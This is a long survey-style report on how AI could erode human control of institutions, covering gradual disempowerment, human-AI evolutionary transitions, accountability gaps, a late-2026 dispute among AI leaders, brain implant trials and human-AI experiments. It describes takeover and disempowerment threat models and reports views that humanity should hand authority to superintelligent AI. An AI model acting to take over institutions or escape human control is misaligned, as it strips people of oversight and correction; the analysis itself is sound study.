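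The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, complained in *AI and Leviathan* (2023) that AI safety mostly concerns AI's direct effects and neglects its indirect effects on institutions. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that developers should align AI with a society's shared and changing norms instead of building fixed preferences into it. But an institution serves many people, who may have no consistent preference as a group. If one voter ranks three policies A, B, C, another B, C, A and another C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so an institution can't simply do what these voters want, however good its AI is.

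### Gradual disempowerment, step by step

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how institutions could slip out of human control. They argue that institutions have served people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, suing and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so even a selfish ruler has to keep enough of them alive and cooperative. Every society so far has needed people in these ways, so the need is easy to overlook.

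People and the economy depend on each other. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for more than a century. Someone can buy a coffee because thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the buyer earns wages too. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to harder ones. AI may be able to do those too. Firms that kept people in every decision would then lose business to firms that did not. Young people who expected to be replaced would have less reason to train, which would make them even easier to replace.

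Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If an economy grew tenfold, from 100 to 1,000 dollars, while labour's share fell from 60% to 9%, total wages would rise from 60 to 90 dollars. Workers would be better off but would direct far less of what the economy does, which is relative disempowerment. If labour's share fell to 3% instead, wages would drop to 30 dollars and the disempowerment would be absolute. People might also have to compete with AI companies for land and energy. In the paper's simplified model, wages first rise and then collapse before automation is complete, so good wages would not show that workers are safe.

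Governments, too, would need their citizens less. The paper compares an AI-powered state with a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and so has less reason to give its people a say. Taxes on AI companies could provide that kind of income. A ruler has to keep the loyalty of soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated weapons and surveillance would remove both limits. Laws drafted and interpreted by AI systems might become too complex for citizens to use without AI. In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that AI could make the state despotic, or could strengthen private groups so much that the state loses its authority.

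The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems also create and pass on ideas, an idea could spread without doing people any good. Kulveit and colleagues offer "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as an early example. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies then took on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm in this case was small, and people did most of the spreading.

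In the last step of the argument, these changes reinforce one another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, then use the resulting laws and attitudes to replace more of them. Fixing one problem may also create another. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages, but citizens who once funded the state now depend on it for money. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence and perhaps in extinction, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

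### Would people really let this happen?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing the loss of control would not be enough to stop it, because each firm and country loses by acting alone. Rules that require human oversight sacrifice some of the value of AI, and the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to evade them. Kulveit and colleagues also respond to the objection that state, market and culture keep each other in check, arguing that influence between institutions can also do harm. For example, tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both policy and public attitudes.

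Another objection came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who suggested in 2019 that people who begin with most of the world's resources and have AI that faithfully serves them could keep their share by copying whatever strategy a rival used to gain influence. A citizen's AI could read a thousand-page bill, spot the loss of a right and help organise a protest. Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this, since their proposed remedies include AI delegates that speak for people. But once wages fall, a delegate has little to bargain with on behalf of someone without savings. Owners may not be secure either. The paper by Kulveit and colleagues cites Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs.

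In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the argument on sociological grounds. He objects that in such scenarios technology drives society, people slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, and feedback always makes matters worse. Real societies, he argues, also have strikes, panics, religious movements and wars, any of which could slow AI down or redirect it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

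A simple sum shows what they disagree about. Suppose that each unit of influence people lose causes a further loss of g units through lobbying, propaganda and so on. The total loss is then

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. If g is 0.5 the total is 2 units, if it is 0.9 the total is 10, and if it is 1 or more the loss never stops growing. Opposition that prevented 0.4 units of further loss at each step would bring 0.9 down to 0.5 and the total from 10 to 2. Kulveit and colleagues describe many things that would raise g, and Jedlička describes many that would lower it, but neither paper measures it. So gradual disempowerment is a mechanism that could work, with no estimate yet of how strong it is.

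Jedlička's criticism also offers limited reassurance, because he expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause serious social upheaval by itself, possibly before such AI exists. People could lose control in an upheaval as well as in a slow decline, and he does not predict that opposition will restore it.

### People and AI as one evolutionary individual

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg compare the growing dependence between people and AI to what biologists call a transition in individuality. In these transitions, things that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger whole that reproduces as a unit. Genes joined to form chromosomes this way, and single cells joined to form animals. The complex cells of animals and plants descend from two microbes, one of which lived inside the other.

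Natural selection acts on anything that varies, reproduces and passes on differences that affect how well it reproduces. For selection to act on human-AI composites, they would have to produce offspring composites that resemble them. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* adds that the parts lose the ability to reproduce independently. Some mechanism usually aligns the parts' interests, such as policing, or a bottleneck in which each new whole starts from one or a few cells.

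Biologists can divide the change in a trait into two parts:

total change = selection between groups + selection within groups

Suppose companies whose staff rely heavily on AI set up more branches than other companies, which raises average reliance by 6 points over some period. If the heaviest users inside each company also tend to lose their jobs, which lowers the average by 2 points, reliance still rises by 4 points, even though relying on AI harms the heaviest users. As selection within groups, such as these job losses, approaches zero, the group evolves increasingly as one individual.

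Rainey (2026) writes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that current language models mostly fail the conditions, because companies retrain and update the models but no human-AI composite has offspring. That could change if AI systems copied themselves, varied and formed partnerships with people, much as the two microbes did, or if parents passed AI on to their children. Rainey (2023) had already pointed out in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that this kind of inheritance would only require institutions to give each child an AI that copied and combined the algorithms of the parents' AI.

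Rainey calls the analysis speculative, and the case for heredity through families looks especially weak. Ten human generations take about 250 years, and if a company replaced everyone's AI model every few months, a child would inherit much more from the company than from the parents. Businesses are more plausible as the new evolutionary unit because they can multiply faster. Rainey describes a firm that encodes its routines, knowledge and training in a portable AI system, copies the system to a new site and recruits new people around it. Markets would then favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably, and those firms would train and keep the people who followed the AI's routines. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, also treats replicating organisations of this kind as the new unit.

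Rainey warns that people could become the subordinate part. When the two microbes merged, one gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. The part best placed to coordinate the whole may end up in charge, and having made AI would not protect people. A press release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), describes a possible future in which AI is the informational hub and people supply reproduction and energy. In it, Hochberg says this would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since in many earlier transitions the parts lost their autonomy and more complex and stable forms of life resulted. That is true of the cell as a whole, but it would not reassure people who object to becoming a subordinate part.

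The two theories also predict different fates for people. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence because nobody needs them. In the other theory, people would be like mitochondria, which are subordinate but which the cell needs to survive. If AI still needed people, it would at least have to keep them alive. AI seems unlikely to need people for energy, because power stations supply it better. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that a human-AI composite could have properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation to think as a single mind.

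### The hopeful view of human-AI societies

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, draws a much more optimistic conclusion from the same biology. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) he argues that life and intelligence have grown by merging simpler parts into larger wholes, and that societies of people and AI continue the process. Part of his evidence comes from an experiment he and his colleagues reported in *Computational Life* (2024). They started with a simulated pool of short random programs, then repeatedly joined two programs, ran them as one that could rewrite itself, and separated them again. In many runs, programs that copied themselves appeared and took over, although nothing in the experiment rewarded copying.

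In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* (2026), James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Agüera y Arcas expect superintelligence to look more like a city than one enormous mind, with many people and AI agents specialising, arguing and checking each other's work. They point out that even a single reasoning model seems to work partly by simulating a debate among different perspectives. They therefore want developers to spend less effort on aligning one AI with one user and more on building institutions for AI, modelled on courts, markets and organisations with checks and balances. This is close to a programme for second-order alignment.

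Evans and his co-authors make a good case that groups solve problems individuals cannot, but they give less reason to think that people would keep their say in such a group. The voices in a model's internal debate, unlike people, have no wages, votes or property to lose. A city can also become richer and more inventive while rising rents drive out longtime residents. Evans and his co-authors rely on checks and balances to keep people from losing their say, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that checks survive when every institution has the same incentive to replace people.

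### The accountability gap

A human-AI society may also make it hard to hold anyone responsible for a mistake. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses a loan. The loan officer can say the software gave the applicant a low score, the software company can say the score was only advice, and the bank can say the officer made the final decision. All three may be telling the truth. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004, arguing that the makers of a machine that learns cannot fully predict its behaviour and so cannot fairly take all the blame. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI raises the same issue for groups of people and AI agents that act badly together.

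The blame often goes to the nearest person, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The software had failed to identify her correctly, Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system drove, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

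Courts can close part of the gap in responsibility by making the organisation pay. When a chatbot gave an Air Canada passenger wrong information about a refund, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate him. Compensation is harder to obtain where no organisation owns the hybrid, as in a market where several companies' pricing programs drift towards high prices without any agreement.

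An official can also be held responsible for a mistake without understanding it. One who approves 1,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each, and could hardly explain any of them a month later. Kulveit and colleagues note that citizens can question human officials, whereas reviewing an AI system's decision may require more AI. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and a co-author go much further, calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", which they say erode expertise, cut decisions short and isolate people from each other. This is too sweeping, since an AI system that kept a clear record of its reasons could make some offices easier to question. But voters cannot vote out the person responsible for a decision if they cannot find out who made it.

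### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, the leaders of AI companies began to argue about these questions in public. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies. He said people in the industry agreed on this because they thought it was inevitable, not because they thought it was good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were his own. That same month, Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quoted an unnamed employee of a large AI company who saw no alternative to rule by a superintelligence. This was not the employee's preferred outcome,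 but he feared extinction more.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills also collected past remarks in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that AI systems might one day lead research and give orders to human scientists. Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the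 company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes Amodei's complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

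The report about Anthropic's staff relies on unnamed sources, and Amodei, Altman, Wang and Ball all work for companies that sell AI. Still, all four say publicly that people should stay in control, while their companies' systems do more and more work without a person. They disagree about which decisions to automate. Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is clear for a self-driving car, but much less clear for a tax office. Assessing a tax return, drafting a regulation, ranking candidates for a judgeship and forecasting the effects of a budget are all tasks. A government could hand each of them to AI for good reasons without ever deciding to hand over government itself, which is how Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose control. Amodei did say that companies may need to slow or stop some uses of AI, including having it develop its successors without adequate human supervision.

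Ball's "silent consensus" could also help bring about what it predicts. Jedlička gives the example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. If the people who build AI believe that human control must end, they have less reason to work on preserving it. But the dispute has already become political, as Jedlička would expect. In the week of the Axios report, Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of handing over decisions is adding to a public backlash.

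## Clinical trials and case reports: implants and added limbs

Much of the debate about merging people with AI concerns devices that nobody has built. Existing brain implants are mainly for people who cannot move or speak, and roughly a hundred people have lived with one for a long time. Healthy people have tried other additions to the body, such as an extra robotic thumb, but mostly for a minute or two each.

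### From electrode to sentence

When someone tries to move a hand or say a word, neurons in the brain's motor cortex fire in a characteristic pattern, even years after an injury or disease has cut them off from the muscles. A brain-computer interface records this activity, and a program called a decoder infers what the person was trying to do. The decoder learns from practice sessions in which the person follows on-screen prompts, so that the recorded brain activity can be matched to known attempts.

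The best-documented speech system belongs to a man whom researchers call T15. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed him for nearly two years. He has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and he was 45 when he joined the BrainGate2 trial in 2023. Surgeons placed four grids of 64 electrodes each in the part of his cortex that controls speech. The system works like this:

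1. Each electrode measures voltage 30,000 times a second. Software counts the spikes that firing neurons produce and measures the strength of the signal, which gives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates how likely it is that T15 is attempting each of the 39 sounds of American English, or none.
3. A language model searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for sequences that fit those sounds, and the words appear on a screen as he goes.
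4. When he stops, a larger language model compares the best candidate sentences and picks one, typically within two seconds.
5. T15 can correct the sentence with his eyes or a cursor, and a synthetic version of his voice from before the illness can read it aloud.

The neural network in step 2 interprets T15's brain activity. The language models know nothing about his brain and contribute only a knowledge of English. In simplified form, the system chooses the sentence with the highest score:

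score = fit to the brain signals × likelihood as English

Suppose the signals fit "cot" twice as well as "cat", but "cat" is 50 times as likely in that sentence. The machine picks "cat", at odds of 25 to 1. That is usually what the person meant, but someone who meant "cot" has to correct it.

For cursor control, a smaller network turns the signals into a speed and direction every 10 milliseconds, and a separate decoder detects clicks, so no language model is needed. At first T15 imagined moving a mouse with his right hand. Later he stopped thinking about the hand and moved the cursor by what he called intuition.

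### In the cortex, on its surface or in a vein

Electrodes that penetrate the cortex, like T15's, can record individual neurons. Neuralink's implant does this with 1,024 electrodes on fine threads, which a robot sews into the brain through a hole in the skull. Electrodes on the surface of the brain record the combined activity of many neurons and damage the tissue less. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared one such surface device, from Precision Neuroscience, in 2025.

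Surgeons can place Synchron's implant without opening the skull. *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians, describes 16 electrodes on a stent, a mesh tube that expands inside a large vein next to the motor cortex. A lead runs back through the jugular vein to a unit under the skin below the collarbone. The standard BrainGate grid has 96 electrodes in direct contact with brain tissue, so it records a much finer signal than Synchron's implant but requires more invasive surgery.

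| Position | What the electrodes record | Electrodes | Main physical risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cortex | Individual neurons | 256 (T15), 1,024 (Neuralink) | Bleeding, seizures, electrodes that move or wear out, sore skin where wires leave the head |
| On the surface | Many neurons together | Up to 1,024 | Infection, bleeding, leaking brain fluid, difficult removal |
| In a vein | Many neurons together, through the vein wall | 16 (Synchron) | Clots, a narrowed vein, a stent that shifts, side effects of anti-clotting drugs |

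Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, conclude that the evidence cannot show which implant position is safest. Alexander (2026), in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, reports that a stroke patient used a single Cortec implant both for stimulation to aid recovery and for controlling a computer.

### How many people, and how well it works

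A review that Xing and colleagues cite counted 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and 165 papers about them, so the number of publications makes the field look larger than it is. Neuralink had 21 participants by January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and 26 by June, according to a social media post relayed in Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026). Synchron has reported on four people in its first trial and six in a later American one. The number of people worldwide with long-lasting implants has probably passed 100, since the review's 67 and Neuralink's 26 already make 93, although *Multifunctional material platforms for neural interfaces* puts it below 100.

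China has moved fastest towards ordinary medical use of brain-computer interfaces. In March 2026 its regulators approved an invasive interface for sale, the first such approval anywhere, and the national health insurer gave it a billing code (Li, 2026, *Chinese regulators aim to accelerate integration of BCI technology with AI*). Elsewhere, most users are still trial participants.

Speech decoding has improved quickly. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), Willett and colleagues decoded a woman's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, but the system got 23.8% of the words wrong with a large vocabulary. T15's system gets less than 1% of words wrong when he tries to read sentences aloud from a screen, at about 31 words a minute. When he mouths them silently, which tires him less, he reaches about 50 words a minute and the system gets 3.5% wrong.

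His own conversations are harder to decode. He rated 53% of his sentences as entirely correct, corrected another 13% and rated 26% as mostly correct, meaning that at least about two thirds of the words were right. The other 8% were wrong. If 96.5% of words come out right and mistakes are independent, a sentence of 11 words, about his average, will be perfect 0.965¹¹ ≈ 68% of the time. The 53% he reported suggests that tests with prepared sentences somewhat overstate the system's accuracy in conversation.

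Before the implant, he communicated at 6.8 words a minute through expert interpreters and 6.3 with a mouse that he moved with his head. With the implant, he averaged 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. Once his carers could start the system without a researcher, he used it on 364 of 397 days. His gain over the rate with interpreters, which would be called augmentation in a human-AI pair, was about 49 words a minute.

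Companies are now running speech trials too. Paradromics announced in September 2026 that its first participant, a Michigan woman with motor neurone disease, had answered open-ended questions in her own words and talked to her grandchildren by phone. In *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, Myle describes a Neuralink patient speaking in a copy of their old voice. Detailed results are still to come.

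For cursors, researchers usually ask the user to click on highlighted squares in a grid and calculate

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

where N is the number of squares. T15 reached 2.90 bits per second on a grid of 14 by 14. Each correct click there is worth about 7.6 bits, so he made one every 2.6 seconds after subtracting mistakes. Three people in a 2017 Stanford study reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7. Neuralink reported 8.0 for its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, and Tesla North gives 8 to 10 for able-bodied people with a mouse. A mouse user is thus already close to the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour in general, which leaves little room for implants to do much better.

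Cheaper equipment can also outperform an implant. On the fine grid, T15 reached 0.80 bits per second with the eye tracker and 2.90 with the implant. With larger squares, T15 reached 2.59 with the eye tracker and 1.67 with the implant. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* therefore calls for trials that compare implants directly with eye trackers and other existing aids on everyday conversation, quality of life and the burden on carers.

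### Complications and fading signals

The BrainGate trials have one of the longest safety records. Between 2004 and 2021 they followed 14 people, who had their implants for an average of 872 days. Xing and colleagues report 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious. About half of the 68 were skin problems, mostly around the socket where wires leave the head. Nobody had a device-related infection inside the skull that required hospital treatment or removal of the implant. On average, each person had about two events per year and one serious event every five or six years, although a few people may account for many of the events.

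Some of the risk comes from the surgery. One BrainGate participant with a history of blood clots in the lungs had another clot while off anti-clotting drugs for the operation, and recovered once treatment resumed. In Synchron's first trial, scans of four people after a year showed no blocked veins, and the eight device-related problems, such as bruising, were all mild. Neuralink said its trials had produced no serious device-related events, according to Tech Digest's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Hits 21 Patients as Brain Implant Trials Scale Up*.

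An implant can also stop working well without hurting anyone. Within weeks of Arbaugh's operation in January 2024, some of the threads pulled out of his brain and his control of the cursor got worse. According to Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient's brain implant is partially 'retracted'*, he did better than before the loss after the company changed the recording software, but the company seems to have disclosed the problem only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* adds Musk's estimate that only 10–15% of Arbaugh's electrodes worked, so better software can apparently make up for the loss of many electrodes.

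Implanted electrode grids have held up better over long periods than many engineers feared. In *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces*, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found that most of the grids in 14 people could still be used to decode intended movement, for up to 7.3 years. But researchers who removed ten grids from three people found damage to the coatings, insulation and tips, which nobody can inspect while the device is in use.

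Xing and colleagues also describe a woman in Utrecht who used a surface implant at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years it was her only way to start a conversation. After about the sixth year she used it less, and eventually her control became unreliable. Engineers found nothing wrong with the device, so better hardware might not have helped her.

### What patients' results mean for healthy people

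These trials generally had no control group. This hardly matters for T15's speech, because people with advanced ALS do not regain speech on their own, so one clear success shows that the method can work. It matters more after a spinal injury. *Perioperative management for invasive brain–computer interface implantation under surgical navigation* reports that a patient had some grip in both hands six months after receiving an implant. With one patient and no comparison group, nobody can tell how much of this came from the implant and how much from rehabilitation or natural healing.

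Small trials are also poor at ruling out harm. If none of n people suffers a particular complication, the highest true risk that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper bound on the risk of serious harm is 53% for Synchron's four participants and 13% for Neuralink's 21. The real risks may be far lower, but trials this small cannot show it. As Bostrom argued, patients may accept risks that healthy people should not. A healthy person would be foolish to accept a 13% chance of serious harm to send messages faster.

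The benefits also transfer poorly to healthy people. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so T15's system would be slower than speech for most of them. A healthy person also uses their motor cortex to move. When T15 attempts to speak or squeeze his fist, only the computer responds, whereas a healthy person who makes the same attempt will speak or squeeze. Trials in paralysed patients don't show whether a healthy person could learn to control a cursor while their hands did something else.

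### Going beyond normal ability

The speech and cursor implants restore lost abilities, and none has taken its user beyond what a healthy person can do. In a borderline case, Hampson and colleagues (2018) stimulated a memory region in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there to locate their seizures. The patients' scores on a memory task rose by more than a third. But epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have restored what the patients had lost. They were also tested only in hospital.

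A few healthy people have given themselves new senses. *Cyborgs, Robots and Society* (2018) describes the artist Neil Harbisson, who has an antenna in his skull that turns colours into sounds, and body hackers with devices that signal earthquakes or indicate when they are facing north. These individual experiments show that people can add senses beyond normal ability, but they don't show how useful those senses are.

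The best evidence on healthy people comes from the Third Thumb, a flexible robotic digit that needs no surgery. The designer Dani Clode invented it. Users wear it on the side of the hand below the little finger and control it with pressure sensors under their big toes. Pressing with one toe pulls the thumb across the palm, pressing with the other pulls it up towards the fingers, and pressing harder moves it further.

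Kieliba, Clode and colleagues (2021), in *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural body representation*, trained 20 people over five days to use an extra robotic thumb. The participants also took it home and wore it for a total of two to six hours a day. They learned to pick up several balls or wine glasses with one hand, and to build a tower of blocks with the thumb while doing arithmetic or wearing a blindfold. A smaller group did the same training with a thumb that did not move.

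Brain scans before and after training showed a change in how the brain represented the augmented hand. Normally each finger has its own pattern of activity in the sensorimotor cortex. After training, the patterns for the fingers of the augmented hand were less distinct, while those for the other hand had not changed. One explanation is that the participants had been using their fingers together in new ways. When the researchers scanned some of them again a week later, the change had faded. This is reassuring for people who wear the thumb for a week, but it doesn't show what would happen to someone who wore it at work for years.

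Clode and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly people learn to use the thumb, with 596 visitors aged 3 to 96 at a public science exhibition in London. After at most a minute of practice, visitors had a minute to move pegs with the thumb alone or foam objects with the thumb and hand together. All but 13 succeeded, or about 98%. The youngest children did worst, and performance among older adults declined with age.

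So healthy people can learn to control an extra body part within minutes. Nobody is born with such a thumb, so in that sense it goes beyond normal ability, but neither study showed that wearers do everyday work better than people with two ordinary hands. Wearers also have to control the thumb with their toes, which is a bigger drawback when climbing a ladder than when sitting at a bench. An implant might avoid this problem by reading signals that no other body part uses, if healthy people have any.

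### Argus II and dependence on a supplier

The Argus II was a retinal implant from the American company Second Sight for people blinded by the disease retinitis pigmentosa. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a processor worn on the belt, which sent signals to 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw flashes and patches of light, from which they could learn to make out a doorway or a kerb. European regulators approved it in 2011 and the FDA in 2013. More than 350 people received the implant, which cost about $150,000, not including surgery.

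The Argus II retinal implant worked, within limits. Da Cruz and colleagues (2016) followed 30 users for five years and compared each user's performance with the system on and off. With it on, about four in five were better at locating a white square on a screen, and half were better at telling which way a bar was moving. Twenty-four of the 30 still had a working implant after five years.

Second Sight stopped making the Argus II in 2019 to focus on a brain implant, and in 2020 it nearly went bankrupt and laid off most of its staff. *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (Strickland and Harris, 2022), published in IEEE Spectrum, describes how this affected users. Some were waiting for their equipment to fail. When Jeroen Perk's processor broke, the company could not repair it, and he got his sight back only by finding spare equipment through other users and doctors. Ross Doerr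 needed a brain scan for dizziness but could not get the company's advice on whether an MRI was safe with the implant.

The electrodes could still have worked with the retina, but the business that repaired the external parts failed, and the users had no substitute for it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold argue that losing an extender can do more harm than gaining it did good. Their point is relevant here because a user might give up a guide dog or lose practice with a cane, and then lose the artificial vision too.

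Brain implants could repeat the Argus II story on a larger scale. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a review of trials, covers 15 studies of implants in the cortex, all of which used electrodes from one company, Blackrock Neurotech. T15 relies on a university team for his decoder, and a Neuralink user relies on Neuralink for both hardware and software. Xing and colleagues want every trial to test a fallback before surgery and to record what happens to participants after the trial ends. Argus II is an awkward precedent for people who hope that merging with AI would keep humans in control, because its users could not control whether their retinal implants stayed on.

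### Leaks, tampering and unchosen words

Speech implants record intimate data. By default, T15's system saves his brain signals and sentences and uses them to train the decoder. He can stop the recording by turning on a privacy mode, which puts a red border round the screen. The neurotechnologist Grégoire Courtine, whom Gordon and Seth quote in their essay on enhancement implants, hopes to collect users' brain data in the cloud and train a "brain GPT" on it. This could improve decoders for everyone, but a leak would expose many people at once, and they couldn't change their brain activity the way they would change a password.

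A device that misreads its user could do as much harm as one that reads them accurately. Gordon and Seth give the example of someone who loses access to finance because a device wrongly detected an intention to gamble. The person might not know about the reading, and would find it hard to disprove.

Gordon and Seth also discuss unauthorised access to a brain interface, known as "brainjacking". If a device only records, an attacker could steal data, move the cursor or produce words the user did not intend, which is serious if the user signs contracts through the device. If it also stimulates the brain, an attacker might cause unwanted sensations or movements, or in some parts of the brain affect mood. The wireless link that lets a company repair a device's software, as Neuralink did for Arbaugh, could also let someone else alter it.

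Even without an attacker, it can be unclear who wrote a sentence. T15 rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct. The sentence is good English, and a listener who did not know him would have no reason to doubt it. Older decoders tended to make obvious errors, but a strong language model turns a poor signal into a fluent sentence. T15 rated about 48,000 sentences as only mostly correct and left them as they were, presumably because fixing them was not worth the effort.

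This is fine for chatting but dangerous when a doctor asks a patient whether to continue life support, since an answer can be 95% accurate and still lack the word "not". *Ethics of brain-computer interface in mental healthcare* lists testimony and consent to treatment among the legal questions that decoded speech raises. A sensible precaution would be to confirm important answers through a channel with no language model, such as looking at "yes" or "no" on a screen, and to keep the neural network's output from before the language model edited it.

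Some systems already go further and write the reply. In 2024 Synchron gave a user with ALS a chat tool, built on OpenAI's models, that suggests answers to choose from. As with Loom, the user supplies only a choice, and picking one of four suggestions provides 2 bits of information. The user has approved the words and is responsible for them, like someone who signs a letter drafted by a secretary. But a tired person may accept a reply that is just good enough, and friends may come to know the model's manner better than the user's. An audible or visible mark on suggested text would at least let friends know which words came from the model.

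### Soldiers, employees and the unenhanced

Military projects have begun with removable devices. Sternstein (2026), in *AI-powered military neurotech*, reports that the US Air Force is funding a $1.2 million study with the company Neurable to test whether headphones with electrodes can track service members' mental fitness. A commander could use such readings to rest an exhausted pilot, but they could also end a pilot's career. Some scientists told Sternstein that AI's ability to monitor soldiers' minds may improve faster than protections for the data. Soldiers' consent also means less than a patient's, because they cannot easily refuse equipment.

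Civilian employers may want similar devices. The Chinese plan that Li describes covers education, entertainment, monitoring workers' vital signs and controlling robots by brain activity. An employee who can in principle decline, but will lose shifts to colleagues who accept, is not much better off than the soldier.

Gordon and Seth worry that enhancement implants could keep widening inequality if rich people buy a mental advantage, use it to earn more and then buy a better implant. The usual reply is that new technology gets cheaper, as phones did, but early buyers might be so far ahead that the cheaper version would not help others catch up. *Cyborgs, Robots and Society* argues that such fears of enhanced "haves" and unenhanced "have-nots" overlook how people adapt technology for themselves, as body hackers do when they make their own devices cheaply. That is plausible for an implant such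 as a magnet or chip under the skin, but much less so for one that requires brain surgery.

Equal access would bring a different problem. Gordon and Seth suggest that if everyone used the same few interfaces, people might learn to think in the ways the software handles best. Speech decoders already create a little of this pressure, because their language models favour common phrases, which makes unusual ones harder to produce.

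Implants have not yet created a gap between enhanced and unenhanced people, because none gives a healthy person a mental advantage worth buying. The current inequality is between patients. Most people with ALS have neither the live-in carers who spend about 20 minutes a day connecting T15 to a cart full of computers nor the university laboratory that is improving his software.

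## Experiments with one person and one AI

Unlike a brain implant, a language model can do most office tasks by itself. Researchers can therefore give the same work to people alone, to the model alone, and to people working with the model, and compare the results.

The largest summary of such experiments is the October 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pools 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. On average, people did better with generative AI than without it (Hedges' g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, pairs scored worse on average than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.35).

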